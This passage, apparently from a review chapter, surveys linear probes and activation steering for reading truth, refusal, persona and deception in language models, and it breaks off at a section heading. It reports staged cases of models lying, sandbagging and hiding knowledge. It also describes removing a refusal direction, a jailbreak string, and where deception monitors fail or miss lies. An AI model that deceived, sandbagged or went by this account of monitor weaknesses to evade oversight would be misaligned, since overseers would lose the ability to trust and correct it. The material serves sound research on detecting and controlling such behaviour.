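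### Contrast-consistent search

All these probes need labels, and people can label only what they already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records an activation for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, to remove the trace of the final word itself. A linear probe then converts the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each text is true. Training adjusts the probe to reduce this loss, averaged over all pairs:

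loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, for confidence, is small when at least one of them is near 0. Here are four possible readings of the pair about cats:

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
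| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Without the confidence term, a probe could achieve a perfect loss by outputting 0.5 for every statement. CCS computes its final answer by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The top row gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, or "yes", and the bottom row gives 0.15, or "no". Both rows have the same loss, so CCS can sort statements into two groups but does not identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the groups was more accurate, so CCS could not score below 50%.

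Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one label, averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%. On GPT-J, the only one with the same basic design as today's chatbots, CCS scored 61.7%, compared with 56.0% for the model's own answers.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by placing wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models were unaffected. UnifiedQA's activations seem to have still carried the right answer when it wrote a wrong one, but the unusual format may have confused the model rather than led it to do anything like lying. Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions had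 a similar effect. Researchers still dispute whether activations contain knowledge missing from a model's answers. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that they mostly do not.

### What else satisfies the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can achieve zero CCS loss by reporting any yes-or-no property of a question. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. A probe that reports whether a question mentions cats can therefore have a lower loss than the sensible reading in the table. The proof does not show that a linear probe can compute every such property, or that training will find such a probe.

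To see what CCS training finds, Farquhar and colleagues used it to classify movie reviews as positive or negative from the activations of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. CCS did well on the plain reviews. Then they randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, and many CCS probes perfectly separated the prompts by the added word. Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the sentiment, but it was no longer their most prominent difference.

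In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the unsupervised methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so Alice's answer was a natural continuation. In another variant, the prompt didn't state Alice's view of the text, but its examples showed Alice deliberately giving wrong answers about companies out of dislike for capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, and they differed from the rest only in their random starting point. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes in the first Alice experiment may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than representing anyone's opinion.

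Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS probes failed in a simpler way on LLaMA-30B. The probes reached a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50 to 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect "not", despite the subtraction step meant to prevent this.

The consistency idea may never have contributed much. When Burns and colleagues instead used the direction along which the paired activations differed most, accuracy was 70.1%, almost as good as CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to fix CCS by grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately, which can remove a distraction like "Banana". But Farquhar and colleagues expect the deeper problem to persist, because a capable model needs to represent what many people believe, and each person's beliefs are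 roughly as consistent as the truth.

### Sparse autoencoder probes

Another way to find candidate directions without labels is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes picking the k dictionary entries whose average strength differs most between the two classes, then training a linear probe on those k strengths alone. A probe with 16 inputs is far less prone to overfitting a small dataset than one with 4,096. The method can fail if the dictionary has no good entry for the concept or if the approximation loses it.

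In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder probes under conditions that should have favored them, with few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data. They found no consistent gain over ordinary probes. Google DeepMind reported the same year that sparse autoencoder probes for harmful requests did worse than plain linear probes on unfamiliar data, and it scaled back its research on sparse autoencoders.

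*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reran Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison on a small open model, Gemma-2-2B. Sparse autoencoder probes and plain linear probes both scored 92.21. A slower method, which searches for the best sparse combination separately for each activation, scored 92.38. That 0.17 lead is hardly larger than the uncertainty in the linear probe's score, and the test data resembled the training data, so an operator has little reason to switch. Dictionary entries may still help an investigator who doesn't yet know which behaviour to look for.

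### Truth, belief and intention

Even a probe that passes every test on true and false statements may be detecting something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could track and score just as well on their data, such as "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "believed by person X". Researchers can rule out some of these, for instance by testing known misconceptions, but not all of them, because they need statements they can label with confidence, and most such statements are widely believed and can be checked.

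An accurate probe does not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices with the help of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster gets every price right by reversing the uncle's advice, but the forecasts are not what the uncle thinks. Calling a probe's output a belief would require at least evidence that the model uses the direction the probe reads.

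These experiments are even further from measuring intention, because falsehood and deception can occur separately. Marks and Tegmark exclude from their definition of truth a case in which a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt. The statement is false but deceives nobody. Deception without falsehood is a bigger problem for a lie detector. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some of the three open models tested reliably misled their audience without stating anything false.

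## Intervention experiments that test whether a model uses a direction

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change its activations along that direction while it runs and see whether the output changes to match. This is *steering*. For a truth probe, the test is whether pushing activations towards "true" makes the model's answers more truthful. (Auditors also steer models for practical ends, such as suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested.)

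### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Most experiments use one of two interventions. One adds a multiple of the direction v to the activation x:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. The other intervention, *projecting out*, removes the part of the activation that lies along v, which must have length 1:

x′ = x − (x·v)v

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 1). The dot product x·v is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

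| | Activation | Projection onto v |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| After adding 2v | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 |
| After projecting out v | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |

Adding 2v to every activation raises its projection onto v by 2, so the differences between inputs stay the same. Projecting out v sets every projection to zero, so the next layer can't use v to tell one input from another. Both interventions leave the part of the activation perpendicular to v unchanged.

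Adding a direction to a model's activations shows whether the direction can produce a behaviour, although a large addition may create activations that never occur in normal use. To test whether the behaviour depends on the direction, researchers project it out of the activations. The behaviour may persist if the model has another way to produce it.

### The 2023 representation engineering paper

Zou, Phan and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, gave the field its name in *Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency* (2023). Much earlier research tried to explain networks from the bottom up, starting with neurons and the connections between them. Zou and colleagues started with high-level concepts and looked for the patterns of activation that went with them. Their reading method, *linear artificial tomography*, works like this for honesty:

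1. Take a set of true statements and place each one in the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest.
2. Record the activation at each token of the reply. (For a concept such as the amount of happiness in a scenario, the prompt asks about the concept, and the method records only the last token.)
3. Subtract one activation in each pair from the other.
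4. Find the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. This is the reading vector, v.
5. Score any new activation x by its dot product with v.

The order of subtraction has to alternate from pair to pair because principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, which can remove the direction the pairs share. For example, the honest-minus-dishonest differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an average of (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component is (0, 1) instead of the shared direction, (1, 0). Reversing the second difference gives (3, 1) and (−3, 1), whose average is (0, 1). Subtracting that leaves (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so the first component is (1, 0).

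Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough, and the method needs labels only to choose a layer and to decide which sign of v corresponds to "honest". Like contrast-consistent search, it can pick up a different feature if that feature varies most. Zou and colleagues report that a few runs on question-answering tests did much worse than average because the examples in the small random sample shared some superficial feature.

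"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" proposed four kinds of test for a reading vector. Correlation tests measure how well the vector classifies examples. Manipulation tests add or subtract it and look for a change in behaviour. Termination tests project it out and look for a loss of performance, and recovery tests put it back after removing the concept. Most of the paper's experiments were correlation or manipulation tests.

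The honesty vector separated held-out honest and dishonest examples with over 90% accuracy, but the paired replies contained the same statements and differed only in the instruction before them, so a direction that merely tracked the instruction would have scored just as well. Zou and colleagues therefore also tried scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. In one, a student with a D− has to report the grade to a teacher whose records are gone. A detector built from the honesty scores of the middle 20 layers reacted strongly when the model claimed a B+, but it also reacted to the words "say that I did better" in a reply that rejected lying. A similar detector for immorality reacted to "use the gun" in harmless text. Both detectors seem to respond to a topic as well as to the behaviour itself. Zou and colleagues left a thorough evaluation to later research.

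Adding the honesty vector to a model that was giving a false answer about the world's highest mountain made it give the true one. Subtracting the vector had the reverse effect. The paper also measures steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The usual score is the share of questions on which the model gives the true option the highest probability.

| | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B |
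|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Adding the reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Adding a contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.1 percentage points comes from the contrast vector on the larger model. The researchers make a contrast vector by running each question under both a truthful and an untruthful prompt and taking the difference. Every question therefore gets its own vector, and the method takes more than three times as much computation. A monitor normally reads one fixed direction, and the fixed reading vector raised the scores by only 3.1 and 6.5 points.

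Zou and colleagues also scored the answers by reading truthfulness from the activations, without steering. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this got 66 to 70% of the questions right, compared with 29.9% for the usual method. They conclude that the model often knowingly gives false answers. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the usual method measures which answer is the most likely text, and a popular misconception is likely text. When the researchers asked the same model how truthful each answer was, it scored 59.2%.

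Zou and colleagues compared five ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a situation is for the person in it. They tested how well each direction classified pairs of scenarios, whether adding it to the model's activations changed the mood of the continuations, and how much accuracy fell after they projected it out. Logistic regression gave the most accurate classifier, but adding its direction had little or no effect on what the model wrote. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" classified and steered well, but projecting it out caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. The difference of means and the first principal component did well on all three tests.

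### Steering towards truthful answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered at a finer scale. Each layer's attention consists of several *heads* that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the residual stream. They trained a linear probe on every head of LLaMA-7B to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. As the model wrote its answers, they shifted the outputs of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes by αsv, where v is the head's truthful direction and s is the standard deviation of its activations along v.

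In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. In Vicuna, another such version, it rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the published scores imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. The main score multiplies the truthful share by the informative share, because a model can be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" every time.

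Li and colleagues also compared several directions in the original LLaMA-7B, using the best strength for each:

| Direction added | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% |
| Linear probe | 34.8% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% |

The random direction is an important control, because any disturbance might change a model's answers. It added only 0.7 points, so most of the gain from the difference of means must come from its specific direction. The probe's direction gained about a third as much as the difference of means, which is consistent with the utility experiment.

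The same shifts, without further adjustment, improved accuracy on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 points. This suggests that the directions have a modest connection with truth beyond TruthfulQA. In another comparison, with less training data, steering raised the main score to 43.5%, compared with 49.5% from putting solved examples in the prompt.

### The refusal direction

The strongest causal evidence concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction whose removal made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests and whose addition made it refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction barely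 changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, so the drop in refusals was not simply a result of general damage to the models. However, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell consistently.

These results show that the direction influences refusal, but they don't show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Whether it represents harm or refusal matters for a monitor, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Arditi and colleagues also studied a nonsense string that stops one small model from refusing. When the string followed a harmful request, the activation along the refusal direction was similar to that for a harmless request. Zou and colleagues had earlier tested a similar string on Vicuna-13B. With the string added, the model refused only 16% of harmful instructions, but a direction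 for harmfulness still separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy.

Each result comes from one string and one model, but later work is consistent with them. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different tokens. A monitor that reads only the refusal direction could miss harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, while one that reads the harmfulness direction might catch them.

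Zou and colleagues used their harmfulness direction to strengthen the model's refusals. Adding the same vector to every activation made it refuse more harmless requests, so they used a conditional version:

x′ = x + sign(x·v)v

This pushes each activation further towards the side it is already on. With the nonsense string, the model refused 83% of harmful instructions, up from 16%, and still followed 92% of harmless ones.

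In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions for 11 sets of requests, from hate speech to questions with missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, a typical pair of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (the dot product after scaling both to length 1), and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, in much the same proportions. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for more context. After the researchers removed the safety direction, models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities.

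Steering with any of the 11 directions increases refusals, but two directions with a similarity of 0.5 can rank the same requests very differently. An operator therefore can't use a steering test to choose which of the 11 to monitor.

### The assistant axis

Some directions represent broad properties, such as the character a model plays. Chat models normally write as a helpful assistant, a role they learn in the later stages of training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) looks for a direction that measures how far a model has moved away from this role. It extends earlier work on *persona vectors*, directions for single traits such as flattery.

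In one study, three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over all fully played roles from the default assistant's average. The resulting direction, the *assistant axis*, lay close to the main direction along which the roles differed. Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim to be someone else. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally said it was a language model, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, an experienced software developer.

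To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted the model's position fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted the change from the previous turn poorly (0.10). The model therefore seems mostly to respond to what the user has just written rather than to slide gradually, and drift may come largely from changes in the user's messages.

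Position on the axis moderately predicted harm. The researchers asked the models harmful questions after 2,750 role-play openings. The correlation between the opening position and the rate of harmful replies was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies, but models far from it often behaved well too. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon does more harm. An alarm based on this axis alone would therefore flag many harmless role-plays.

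Lu and colleagues then limited the movement with *activation capping*, which intervenes only when the projection falls below a floor τ:

x′ = x − min(x·v − τ, 0)v

In the earlier example, x·v = 2.6. If τ = 3, the minimum is −0.4, and the new activation is x + 0.4v = (3.24, 1.32), with a projection of exactly 3. If τ = 2, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers capped activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that used a role to draw out harmful replies, capping reduced these replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. The researchers chose the layers and the floor using their results on these same measures, so the 60% figure may be somewhat too high.

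That reduction was measured on deliberate attacks. For drift in ordinary conversation, the evidence is a handful of examples. In one, Qwen's reply to a user with growing delusions included the line "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama's reply endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen's reply was hedged, and Llama's identified signs of serious distress. These cases are encouraging but too few to give a rate, and the users were either AI models or people playing a part.

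The axis may also miss some kinds of drift. Lu and colleagues' models stayed in character during coding work, but *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially and others hardly at all. The two results don't directly conflict, because *ContextEcho* used sessions of hundreds of steps and measured writing style and self-description, not activations. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale and doesn't treat it as the model's single true assistant direction.

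### Uneven effects and side effects

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested difference-of-means vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as flattery and willingness to accept correction. For each question, they measured the slope of the model's preference for the target answer as they increased α. An average slope of 1 could mean that every question had a slope of 1, or that half had a slope of 3 and half a slope of −1. Many of the datasets were closer to the second case, with steering reducing the preference for the target answer on almost half the questions.

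Part of the reason was the answer format. The researchers had balanced the data so that the target answer was equally often "A" and "B", but some vectors still worked much better when it was one particular letter. Vectors also tended to lose some of their effect when the instructions in the prompt changed. They transferred best between prompts under which the model already behaved similarly, which is a problem for steering a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

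Steering can also change behaviours that nobody meant to change. When Zou and colleagues added a direction for happiness to a chat model, both its tone and its response to harmful requests changed. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured 990 possible side effects across three models and five steering methods. Of these, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful effects were also larger, accounting for 84.3% of the total squared size. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), earlier studies found that making two directions perpendicular does not stop them from interfering with each other, and that the similarity between directions poorly predicts the outcome.

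Side effects matter less for a monitor that only reads activations, but they make steering experiments harder to interpret. If adding an "honesty" direction also makes a model more cautious, a rise in truthful answers may come from the caution. Prompting is often a better way to change behaviour than steering. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on two Gemma models and found that prompting beat every activation-based method for steering, while activation-based methods such as the difference of means were the best at detecting concepts.

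### Choosing a direction for a monitor

The best detector and the best steering direction differ because a trained probe uses anything that helps it classify. In the earlier example of patterns and filters, the filter (1, −1) was the best detector of deception. But adding it to an honest activation also lowers the second number, which deception never does, so the model may not respond as it would to deception.

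*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to the parts of activation space that have the most influence on later layers. Median accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially. Some of an ordinary probe's accuracy therefore comes from patterns that have little effect on later layers. Zou and colleagues argue that reading methods which also allow control deserve more trust, because the evidence for them is causal. Patterns with little effect on later layers may also be the first to break down under distribution shift, but the accuracy figures don't test this, and an operator would have to compare both probes on unfamiliar data to find out.

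A probe's accuracy can also be significantly above chance when its direction has no effect on the model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) projected out three directions for capitulation, in which a model gives in and changes its answer. The directions had validation scores of 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778, all statistically significant. Removing either of the first two changed nothing, while removing the third reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a general threshold, but the result is a good reason not to treat statistical significance as evidence that a model uses a direction.

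Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee an effect either. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how far apart a direction's positive and negative examples lay and how well it steered. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) predicted steering much better by measuring how closely a concept lines up with the model's final output step. Concepts such as a place's continent lined up well, and steering affected them strongly. Concepts related to whether a number is odd or even did not line up, and steering had little effect on them even where the model represented them in a non-linear form.

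A failed steering test is therefore a poor reason to discard a probe that detects well. A probe can also pass the test and still raise false alarms. Steering with the honesty direction could make a model lie or stop lying, but the detector built from that direction still reacted to an honest reply that mentioned lying. Linear probes take little compute, so an operator could run both the most accurate probe and one restricted to directions that affect the model's behavior, and send the cases where they disagree to a text monitor.

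## Tests on prompted lies and staged scenarios

Because models can deceive without stating falsehoods, a probe for deception needs training examples of a model deceiving someone. The easiest ways to get such examples are to instruct the model to lie or to put it in a scenario that gives it a reason to deceive.

### The strategic-deception probe

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe on prompted lies, then tested it in staged scenarios where the model had something to hide.

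As in the 2023 representation engineering paper, each factual statement appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. Here, though, a logistic regression probe learns to tell from the activation at each token which instruction came before. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. The probe gets the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the statement true or false. It therefore can't learn to detect falsehood, and the hope is that it learns to detect the intention to deceive.

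The researchers scored each new reply by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens. They set the threshold using replies to ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset, aiming for only 1% of those replies to exceed it.

In the insider trading tests, the model plays a stock trader who acts on a confidential tip and must then explain the trade to a manager. In the sandbagging test, it deliberately does badly on questions about its abilities. In the role-play test, it plays characters with a reason to lie, such as an injured athlete whose coach fields only healthy players. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on scenarios such as insider trading and sandbagging. The main result was that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate.

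### The threshold error

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary replies. It should have averaged the scores within each reply first and taken the 99th percentile of those averages. With the threshold corrected, the share of deceptive role-play replies caught fell from 96% to 73.2%. The paper gives no corrected figures for the other scenarios.

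As a simplified example, suppose an operator sets the threshold on 100 harmless replies. Of these, 97 are 100 tokens long, and every token scores 1. The other three are five tokens long, with average scores of 3, 4 and 5. The short replies supply 15 of the 9,715 tokens, so the 99th percentile of token scores is 1, while the 99th percentile of the replies' average scores is 4. The operator then tests the probe on ten deceptive replies, seven that score 6 and three that score 2.

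| Threshold | Harmless replies above it | Deceptive replies above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (from tokens) | 3% | 100% |
| 4 (from replies) | 1% | 70% |

The AUROC is 0.991 in both cases, because the ranking of the replies has not changed.

The published threshold must also have been too low, since correcting it reduced the number of replies caught, so the original probe was raising false alarms on more than 1% of ordinary chats. Short replies with high scores are one possible cause, but Cooney and colleagues don't say what the cause was. Pooling tokens could easily have made the threshold too high instead, because single tokens usually vary more than averages do. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable and that changing the layer could greatly alter the share of deception caught.

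### Liars' Bench

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests whether detectors work across different kinds of lie. It contains lies and honest replies that four open models wrote in seven settings. The simplest is instructed deception, in which a system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive about a factual statement. In another setting, according to *Telling FIBS* (2026), the researchers trained models to answer true-or-false questions wrongly whenever the prompt began with a trigger, such as a male first name.

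Cooney and colleagues summarise the results as near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings, both for probes and for a method that asks the model unrelated follow-up questions. Detectors did especially badly when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) break down results for four settings in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, using logistic probes two-thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1. They trained one probe on 1,000 examples from a separate dataset of lies, and a separate probe for each setting on that setting's own examples.

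| What the model lies about | AUROC, trained on other lies | AUROC, trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human, when told to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it was trained to hide | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question about a hazardous subject | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

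The probes in the last column differ from the others not only in training data but also in reading activations after a follow-up question about deception. Even so, the activations in each setting contain information that separates lies from honest replies. The probe trained on other lies either fails to separate the two or scores honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

Kretschmar and colleagues had reported a similar AUROC, 0.12, for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B in the same setting, so the 0.13 is not peculiar to one model. Scores may be this low because the lie is a cautious denial, while the honest reply admits to dangerous knowledge. A probe that responds to improper content would therefore rate the honest reply as more deceptive than the lie. Reversing the scores of the probe that got 0.13 would raise its AUROC to 0.87 in this setting but lower it to 0.16 in the first.

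Some of the labels in the multiple-choice setting may be wrong. Kretschmar and colleagues count an answer as a lie if the model answers correctly in harmless contexts but wrongly in a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the official answers in the examples for Llama 3.3 70B, and it disagreed with 13% of them in the honest examples and 34% in the lies. Wrong labels could help explain why even the probe trained on the multiple-choice setting reached only 0.82.

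### What a probe adds to a text monitor

In a staged scenario, a monitor can often detect the lie from the transcript alone. For example, a monitor that has read the confidential tip can recognise a false report to the manager without using activations. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) therefore measures how much a probe adds by comparing a text monitor alone with one that also has the probe's scores. The probes helped, but *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes their advantage as weak.

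Parrack and colleagues also pointed out that a short lie surrounded by honest text could go undetected if token scores are averaged. If each token of a ten-token lie scores 5 and the other 90 tokens in the reply score 0, the average is only 0.5, which could fall below the threshold. Using the highest token score instead would catch the lie, but a single honest token with a high score could then trigger a false alarm.

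Using data from Liars' Bench, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to detect lies from the text of a reply, then added the model's word probabilities, and then its hidden layers, starting from the last. Adding the last layer improved detection the most, and further layers helped little. More layers did not always help with kinds of lie missing from the training data. But the networks had at most 30,000 parameters, so those given only text were far weaker than a language model reading the same transcript. The result shows that even a small network can extract useful information from activations, but it does not show that a probe would beat a good text monitor.

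### Probes aimed at particular kinds of deception

If a single probe fails on some kinds of lie, an operator could train one for each kind. Natarajan and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B, keeping the 2025 method but changing the paired instructions. They wrote 16 pairs for types of deception such as bluffing, concealment and giving a convenient answer under pressure. For concealment, one instruction is to be transparent about the basis for claims, and the other is to hide how the model knows things or omit relevant context.

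The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the factual statements. A repeat on Llama 3.3 70B gave 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements. But one would expect the same result if the probes were detecting the instructions themselves.

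They then compared the original instructions with the best of the 16 pairs on ten test sets, several from MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure models to lie.

| Test | Original instructions | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
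| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The right-hand column overstates what an operator could achieve, because the researchers chose the best probe for each test using that test's own labels. A single probe chosen in advance on separate examples averaged 0.721. When they split each test set in half, the same probe was best on both halves 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The differences between probes are therefore partly real, but an operator would still need labelled examples of the deception in question to choose the best probe.

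Natarajan and colleagues also tested whether probes do well on the type of deception they are named for. For each of the 16 types, they generated a new test set by instructing the model to behave that way. The matching probe beat the original probe in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in eight, compared with three expected by chance. These results moderately support targeted probes, although the test again used instructed deception. Some probes also did well on many types, so they may share a more general signal.

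Even the best targeted probes scored well below what probes can achieve on these activations. Probes trained on a test set's own examples scored at least 0.993 on held-out examples in nine of the ten tests.

### Generalisation as a choice of subspace

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) argue that this gap arises because an ordinary probe gives too much weight to directions that don't work in new settings, even though the training data already contains directions that do.

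Suppose deceptive replies in the training scenario are on average 3 higher than honest ones on one activation component, which reflects the subject, and 1 higher on another, which reflects deception. A difference-of-means probe then uses the direction (3, 1). In a new scenario, an honest reply at (2, 0) scores 6 and a deceptive one at (1, 1) scores 4, so the probe ranks the honest reply as more deceptive. A probe restricted to the second component scores them 0 and 1 and ranks them correctly.

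Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-play replies from Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They broke the role-play activations into principal components, kept the 100 that explained the most variation, and looked for a small subset on which a probe would transfer. One method added components one at a time, using labelled examples from the new scenario to choose them but training the probe only on role-play. It selected 8 to 15 components. Another method used no data from the new scenario. They had a language model examine the replies at either end of each component, describe what they had in common and rate how well the contrast would carry over to other settings. They kept the 19 components with the highest rating.

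| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on full role-play activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new scenario | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new scenario itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row shows that role-play data can produce a good probe for both scenarios if someone knows which components to keep, but finding them without labels is hard. Letting the language model choose the components closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. Keeping the components that the role-play probe relied on most did no better than using the full activations. A second insider trading test, in which the manager asks for confirmation, was uninformative because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874.

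These results come from one small model and one training set. The researchers did not intervene on the components, so the descriptions of what each one represents are guesses.

### Lying, obeying and playing a part

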